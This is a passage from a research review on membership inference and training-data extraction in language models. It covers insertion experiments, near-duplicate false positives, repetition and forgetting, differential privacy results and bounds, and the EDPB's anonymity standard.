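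The same subtraction raised the AUC of Min-K%++ from 0.559 to 0.665, still well below that of the plain mean change. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order for the two scores used alone, with average AUCs of 0.66 for Min-K% and 0.56 for Min-K%++. It matched members and non-members from OLMo 2's training stages on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date, but not on how hard the texts were to predict. Differences in difficulty may therefore explain some of Min-K%'s success in that benchmark, though the two studies also used different kinds of text.

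Identifying particular members remains difficult even with these improvements. Banaei and colleagues counted how many members an auditor could flag while aiming to keep non-members to 5% of the flagged documents. In pools where half the documents were members, the auditor flagged none of the 4,832 members using the plain mean change and about 54 using the standardized score. Screening each domain separately raised the standardized score's count to 1,265, but that count fell to 5 when only 5% of the pool were members.

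### Short posts and long papers

The average effect was similar in every domain, but the detection rate varied. The table uses the exact counterfactual and a separate threshold for each group. Banaei and colleagues do not report the values missing from the table.

| Documents | Pairs | Effect, nats per token | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR, mean change | TPR at 1% FPR, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
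| Stack Exchange posts | 1,000 | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% | – |
| Wikipedia pages missing from the training snapshot | 600 | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% | 50.8% |
| Wikipedia pages created after the cutoff | 1,000 | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% | 28.5% |
| arXiv papers, full | 1,982 | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| arXiv papers, shortened | 250 | 0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% | – |

Stack Exchange posts and arXiv papers gained almost the same amount from insertion, but the test found 52.0% of the posts and 5.5% of the papers. Posts are short and often formulaic, and the scores of held-out posts barely changed, so a small extra gain stands out. The scores of held-out papers changed by widely varying amounts, which makes a gain of the same size harder to detect.

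Using more of a document's tokens makes it easier to identify, because averaging reduces noise, but only up to a point. Among papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC was 0.587 using the first 16 tokens and 0.726 using the first 4,096, and the rest of the paper added almost nothing. Token noise accounted for only 9% of the variance between pairs of arXiv papers, compared with 45% for the shorter documents. The other 91% came from differences between whole papers, which extra text doesn't remove.

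The experiment's design may exaggerate the contrast. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, so training on other documents of the same kind could raise the likelihood of papers the most. With fewer papers in the mix, the likelihood of held-out papers might have changed less, and inserted papers might have been easier to identify.

### Documents that nobody inserted

Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token even though neither model had trained on them. This spillover is larger than the membership effect for arXiv papers, which was 0.0232. An inserted paper therefore gained about 0.065 in total, nearly two-thirds of which did not depend on that paper being in the data. A separate pool of arXiv papers outside the pairs gained a similar 0.0440. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and Stack Exchange posts 0.0066.

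The shift probably arose because the model learned from the inserted papers how such papers are written. Some of it could come from technical differences, since Banaei and colleagues trained on 16 graphics processors with a different attention implementation, while AI2 had used 256. The largest gain occurred in the domain with the most inserted text, which suggests that the data caused the shift. But the smaller domains did not follow that pattern, so the study does not establish that spillover grows with the amount of related text.

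An auditor who compared the two models without held-out documents from the same domain would mistake spillover for an effect of membership. Over all 4,832 pairs, this mistake would have roughly doubled the apparent effect. The problem is at least as serious in fine-tuning. In Chen and colleagues' Khan Academy experiment, the shared gain was about five times the membership gap.

Near-copies make the problem much worse. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on news articles, many of which appear on several sites in slightly different versions. For each article, they used models trained on neither the article nor its near-copies to set a threshold with a target false-positive rate of 1%. When a model had been trained on a near-copy but not on the article itself, the test flagged the article as training data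 99.70% of the time.

Other scores failed in the same way. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, Min-K% flagged 97% of the absent articles and the Error Zone score flagged 63%. Paraphrases that shared the meaning but few of the words had much less effect, with a false-positive rate of 10%. Removing close duplicates before training did not solve the problem, because the less similar versions that remained still caused false positives.

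In a smaller experiment on WikiText, Liu and colleagues could still identify the exact passage almost perfectly when they calibrated the test on models that had also been trained on its near-copies. The exact text has its own effect, but detecting it requires comparison with a model trained on the related texts. Without such a model, a high score may mean only that the training data contained something similar.

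### Repetition and forgetting

Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers more than once. The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Effect, nats per token | Effect size (d_z) | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 1.50 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2.21 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | – | – |
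| 32 | 0.7258 | – | 100% |

The standardized effect size grew more slowly than the raw effect because papers also varied more as the number of copies increased. The test missed most members at four copies but found most of them at eight. These detection rates are rough, since each level from 2 to 16 copies had only about 100 pairs and the highest level had 40. From eight copies upwards, the threshold depended on a single held-out paper.

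A larger model shows the same pattern. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and randomly assigned texts to appear from 0 to 256 times. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58 for texts that appeared once and 0.72 to 0.94 for those that appeared 16 times.

The effect of a single exposure also faded during training. Banaei and colleagues measured it every 1,000 updates. For documents inserted before update 4,000 of 23,852, the effect peaked at 0.0843 nats and fell to 21% of that peak by the end. For those inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at only 0.0217 nats, but 82% of that remained. Documents inserted early and late in mid-training were therefore about equally detectable at the end, so the fading can't be seen from the final OLMo model alone.

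Multiplying each peak by the share that remained gives about 0.018 in both cases. Early documents had a stronger effect because the learning rate was higher, but more training followed and reduced it further. These two influences cancelled out under this learning-rate schedule, but there is no reason to expect the same under others. The true peaks were probably higher than measured, since the first measurement came on average about 500 updates after the insertion.

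### After post-training

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Banaei and colleagues post-trained both models with AI2's three-part recipe. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour better answers over worse ones, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for answers that pass a program's check.

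| Stage | Effect, nats per token | Effect size (d_z) | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.71 | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| After SFT | 0.0155 | 0.65 | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| After DPO | 0.0199 | 0.58 | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| After RLVR | 0.0196 | 0.55 | 0.697 | 4.7% |

The full post-training recipe left 89% of the average effect in place, so post-training is not a reliable way to remove traces of earlier data. But it changed which documents showed the effect. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32.

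AUC fell most for Stack Exchange posts, which had been the easiest to identify, dropping from 0.962 to 0.745. For arXiv papers, it rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737. These figures use the counterfactual model after identical post-training as the reference, and no outside attacker would have that model.

### One small model, trained once

Banaei and colleagues chose the mean log-likelihood change as their main score in advance. Many of their other results were exploratory, including those on the standardized score, domain-specific thresholds, collections, forgetting and post-training. The average effect of 0.0221 is therefore better supported than the 31.4% detection rate, which combines two of the exploratory choices. The inserted documents always started at the beginning of a training window, which may have made them easier to detect.

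Despite randomization, a difference in text format biased the comparison for one group of papers, which the main results leave out. The inserted papers were in LaTeX, a source format for scientific papers, but the researchers scored their held-out partners as text extracted from PDFs. Scores from the counterfactual model, which was trained on neither set, distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers scored both sets in the same format, the AUC fell to about 0.48.

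The study also had only one training run with the insertions, so it can't show whether a second run would expose the same documents. Hayes and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would. In their experiments on pretrained models, randomness in training made many decisions about single texts so unstable that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, even when the overall AUC was better than chance.

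Larger models might leak more. In *OLMo-Detect*, attacks on the OLMo 2 family became more successful as model size rose from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off. Wei and colleagues likewise found that their 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than their 1-billion-parameter model from the same number of copies. Their attacks performed near chance on single insertions, but this doesn't rule out a stronger effect in the larger model. Those attacks used no reference, and attacks without one also did little better than chance on OLMo 2 1B.

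## Repeated email addresses and phone numbers: likelihood gaps compared with extraction

A membership test can show at most that a text was in the training data. Extraction gets the model to output training content that the person querying it did not already have. Under the widely used definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), a string is extractable if the model produces it when prompted with the words that preceded it in the training data, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", the number is extractable when the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789".

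A high likelihood does not guarantee extraction. Suppose an email address has eight tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding outputs the whole address if every other token is less likely at each position. But if another token has a probability of 0.4 at one position, greedy decoding picks that token instead, even though the likelihood of the address is the same.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured likelihood gaps and extraction on the same email addresses and phone numbers, and varied how often each appeared in the fine-tuning data.

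### How the experiment worked

The researchers planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data. Each planted example gave the model a passage that stopped just before one of these values and trained it to respond with the missing value. They built another 1,000 examples the same way and left them out of training as references.

| Copies of each value | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
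|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 200 | 150 | 150 | 120 | 100 | 80 |

This made 8,450 planted examples, which they mixed with 75,000 ordinary ones for classifying news, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and finding personal details in text. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with LoRA, training each with three random seeds. Each run lasted three epochs, so a value with 50 copies appeared 150 times in training. One model, VaultGemma-1B, had been pretrained with differential privacy.

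The loss gap is the references' mean loss minus the members' mean loss, so a positive gap means the model predicted members better. It uses only the fine-tuned model, so it relies on the two groups having been equally hard to predict before fine-tuning. The groups did not differ significantly in value length or in the mix of email addresses and phone numbers.

They also calculated exposure, which ranks a planted value's loss among those of the references. In its standard form,

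exposure = log₂(number of references) − log₂(rank)

With 1,000 references, a value that the model predicts better than all of them has an exposure of about 10, and one in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1. If training had no effect, the average exposure would be about 1.4.

To test extraction, the researchers prompted each model with the text before the value and counted a success if the value appeared anywhere in the output.

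### Gap, membership and extraction side by side

The table shows the results without any privacy protection. The AUC is for WBC, the window-based membership score.

| Model | Loss gap | AUC | Extracted, 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.638 | 0.738 | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
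| Gemma-3-1B | 0.227 | 0.514 | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.212 | 0.697 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

The loss gap ranks the four models in the same order as extraction, but the AUC does not. Membership inference was close to chance on Gemma-3, yet extraction recovered most of the values that had 50 copies. VaultGemma had the second-highest AUC, but its extraction rate was the last to rise.

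The gap and the AUC are averages over all 800 values, only 80 of which had 50 copies. If those 80 all scored above every reference and the other 720 scored no differently from the references, the AUC would be only 0.55. A gap of 2.3 on the 80 values and zero on the rest would average 0.23, about the figure for Gemma-3. The average can therefore be small even when anyone with the right prompt could extract a group of the values.

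Different values had different numbers of copies, so some of the trend could come from the values themselves. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues planted the same 50 values in Gemma-2 at five levels of repetition. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty, which shows that repetition caused the increase.

The number of copies needed also depends on the training settings. The main experiment used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for every model, which is low for LoRA. A separate audit used settings chosen for each model's performance on the ordinary tasks, and the models that had needed more copies before leaking in the main experiment leaked with far fewer.

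| Model, tuned settings | Loss gap | AUC | Extracted, 1 copy | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.481 | 0.981 | 7.4% | 94.4% | 97.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.273 | 0.660 | 0.3% | 69.3% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3.992 | 0.965 | 29.8% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 3.718 | 0.984 | 4.4% | 95.8% | 97.5% |

With ten copies, extraction from VaultGemma went from 0% to 95.8%. A single copy was enough to extract 29.8% of values from Gemma-3, though this varied widely between seeds. Ten copies are therefore not safe in either model under these settings, although the first table could suggest they are.

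### Repetition matters less for names in hospital records

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker link between repetition and extraction. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries. How often a name occurred in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the learning rate was ten times higher.

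The training task probably explains some of the disagreement. Noor and colleagues trained their models to output the planted values, whereas the hospital names appeared only in the input and were not needed to write the follow-up plans. Szep and colleagues suggest that context and usefulness for the task matter more than frequency.

Their measure was also noisier. The attack supplied the first letter of the name and counted any name in the dataset as a match. The model produced 9,638 matches before fine-tuning and 11,754 afterwards, so many of the matches were probably common names it could guess. The planted values are much harder to guess, as the near-zero rates with one copy in the main experiment confirm. The hospital result is a good reason not to judge risk in ordinary records by repetition alone, but it does not undermine the controlled experiment.

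### Predicting which values the model will reveal

Noor and colleagues tested whether an auditor could use likelihood scores to find the particular values at risk. They compared the planted values they had extracted with those they had not. The table gives the AUC (which they call AUROC) for telling the two groups apart. They pooled the results for the four models, with and without gradient clipping.

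| Score | Pooled AUROC for predicting extraction |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.691 |
| Exposure | 0.689 |
| WBC | 0.544 |

Exposure does no better than loss because, within one model, it is just a ranking by loss. WBC was barely better than chance, even though it is a stronger membership test than raw loss in many settings.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-2 fine-tuned on Enron emails, where loss and Min-K% tracked extraction more closely than scores that adjust for how hard a text is. The paper attributes this to the fact that extraction depends on the probability the model gives a text now, while adjusted scores measure how far that probability has risen. A phone number whose probability has risen from one in a billion to one in a million shows a strong effect of training but remains very hard to extract. One exception to the pattern is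 VaultGemma, for which WBC predicted extraction better than loss did (AUROC 0.661 against 0.508).

The number of copies is a far better predictor than any of these scores, with a pooled AUROC of 0.90 when calculated from the paper's extraction rates. An outsider does not know how often a value occurs in the data, but the organisation that owns the data can count. For values that the model learns to output, the organisation would probably learn more by counting copies before training than by running a membership attack afterwards.

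### Clipping delays extraction, and noise stops it in these tests

Noor and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with DP-SGD and with gradient clipping alone, to separate the effect of clipping from the effect of the added noise.

| Model | 10 copies, unprotected | 10 copies, clipping only | 50 copies, unprotected | 50 copies, clipping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 88.1% | 40.8% | 100% | 100% |
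| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64.4% | 2.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 45.8% | 45.0% |

Clipping greatly reduced leakage at ten copies in the two models that leaked early, but not at fifty, and it increased leakage in Gemma-3. The difference between ten and fifty copies is probably because clipping limits how much one example can change the model in one step, but doesn't stop the effects of 50 copies from adding up. Clipping barely reduced accuracy on the ordinary tasks.

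With noise added as well, at ε = 5, the loss gap shrank to at most 0.026 in absolute value, and the WBC AUC was between 0.453 and 0.497. Greedy decoding extracted none of the 800 values in three training runs of each of four models, a total of 9,600 attempts. Drawing ten random outputs for each value also extracted none.

This protection made the models much worse at their tasks. The sentence task in the table has three possible answers, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for finding some of the personal details in a text.

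| Model | News accuracy, unprotected | News accuracy, DP-SGD | Sentence accuracy, unprotected | Sentence accuracy, DP-SGD | Personal details F1, unprotected | Personal details F1, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% | 0.993 | 0.828 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% | 0.989 | 0.789 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% | 0.967 | 0.745 |
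| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% | 0.965 | 0.634 |

Given these figures, the models may have revealed nothing because they had learned little. The audit with tuned settings mostly resolves this concern. In that audit, Gemma-2 at ε = 5 reached an F1 of 0.962 on personal details and 79.2% on the sentence task, compared with 87.2% without protection. Greedy decoding still extracted nothing at any of the three repetition levels tested. Results were almost the same at ε = 3, 5 and 8.

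### Why zero extractions does not mean zero risk

The 9,600 attempts are weaker evidence than they seem because most involved values with few copies, which were hard to extract even without protection, and the three training runs reused the same values. Only 80 values had 50 copies, and extracting none of them is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true extraction rate of up to 3.7%.

A more persistent attacker might also succeed. If one output contains the value with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent outputs is

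1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/10,000, the value has a 0.1% chance of appearing at least once in ten outputs and a 63% chance in 10,000. Liu, Evans and Xiong also point out that an attacker may be able to control how the model picks its tokens. If the correct token is the r-th most likely, an attacker who restricts the choice to the top r tokens and makes them about equally likely gives it a chance of nearly 1/r. If greedy decoding misses a value only because the correct token ranks second at one position, the value could then appear in up to half of the outputs.

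The formal guarantee does not fill this gap for repeated values. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, show that under (ε, δ)-differential privacy,

chance of extraction ≤ e^ε · κ + δ

where κ is the chance of guessing the value without the protected record. DP-SGD usually protects one training example at a time, so for a value with k copies, ε becomes kε and δ grows too. Consider a random seven-digit phone number, which an attacker could guess with probability one in ten million. With the experiment's ε of 5 and δ of 0.00001, the limits are:

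| Copies | Highest chance of extraction that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025% |
| 2 | 0.37% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 or more | No limit |

The guarantee is also weak for values that are easy to guess. If an attacker could guess an email address one time in a hundred from a name and an employer, the guarantee would not rule out near-certain extraction, even with one copy. The experiments found no extraction at 50 copies, but the guarantee is too weak to ensure that result.

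Models trained with DP-SGD have also done much better than these limits in other tests. Che and colleagues privately fine-tuned 410-million-parameter Pythia models on up to eight copies of a secret and extracted nothing, even with ε as high as 16. Without private training, the models' memorization score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight.

Szep and colleagues did recover names after fine-tuning with differential privacy, but most of these could be guesses. When they supplied the first letter, their attack recovered the correct name 27 times on average, compared with 46 times after ordinary fine-tuning and 25 times from the base model, which had not been fine-tuned on the records.

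Using GPT-2 and the Enron emails, Liu, Evans and Xiong reached a less favourable conclusion about DP-SGD. It reduced extraction, but lowering ε gave only limited further reductions, especially for ten-token passages. They assumed an ideal attacker and counted any passage from the emails, including boilerplate that a model can produce without having seen the email it came from. Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from producing text that was already predictable. This limitation matters for copyright, but much less for a private phone number.

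### Which harm to measure

Whether to measure membership or extraction depends on what would harm the people in the data. Membership in a clinic's fine-tuning data can reveal an illness, so a reliable membership test is a serious breach even if the model never outputs any of the records. If a shop fine-tunes a model on customer messages, membership may reveal little more than that someone once wrote in, and the greater danger is that the model will output an email address or phone number.

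The harm from extraction also depends on what the attacker already knows. In one of the planted examples, the text before the email address asks for feedback on a publication about radio waves, so completing it reveals the address but nothing else about its owner. If an attacker extracts a phone number using preceding text that names a patient and a diagnosis, they already have the most sensitive information and gain a way to contact the person.

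Average membership scores can miss the extraction of email addresses and phone numbers. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested Pythia-6.9B on 500 documents from its pretraining data that contained an email address or phone number. With 32 outputs per document, the model reproduced the exact identifier for 83 documents (16.6%), excluding identifiers it also produced after unrelated text. Yet on separate test sets, membership scores based on sampled outputs did not significantly improve a classifier that used only the texts.

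The identifiers in Maricato's result came from pretraining data and may have occurred many times, so the same rate should not be expected from fine-tuning. The rate was 35.8% in code and 12.1% in prose, and code is the most heavily duplicated part of that dataset. Removing near-duplicate documents made no detectable difference in a smaller Pythia model, perhaps because the same address can still appear in many different documents.

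### A regulator's standard

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. For each person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract that person's personal data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that queries could produce it, intentionally or not.

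The Opinion gives no number for "insignificant". According to the Opinion, authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on the training data, the other information available to an attacker, the cost and time involved, and current technology. A public model may need to withstand stronger attacks than one that only employees can use. The Opinion lists differential privacy among the measures that count in a developer's favour, but no single measure is decisive.

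Because the standard applies to every person, an average loss gap or AUC cannot show that a model meets it. In the main experiment, greedy decoding on unprotected LLaMA-3.2-1B extracted 0.2% of the values with two copies. This was one success in 450 attempts, but it still revealed a person's number. A developer would need to test the most exposed records directly, including those that occur most often, with the strongest attacks an outsider could realistically mount.

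The EDPB also says membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios, and being in a clinic's training data is itself information about a patient. If the anonymity standard covers membership inference, a clinic could not call its model anonymous just because nobody had extracted text from it.
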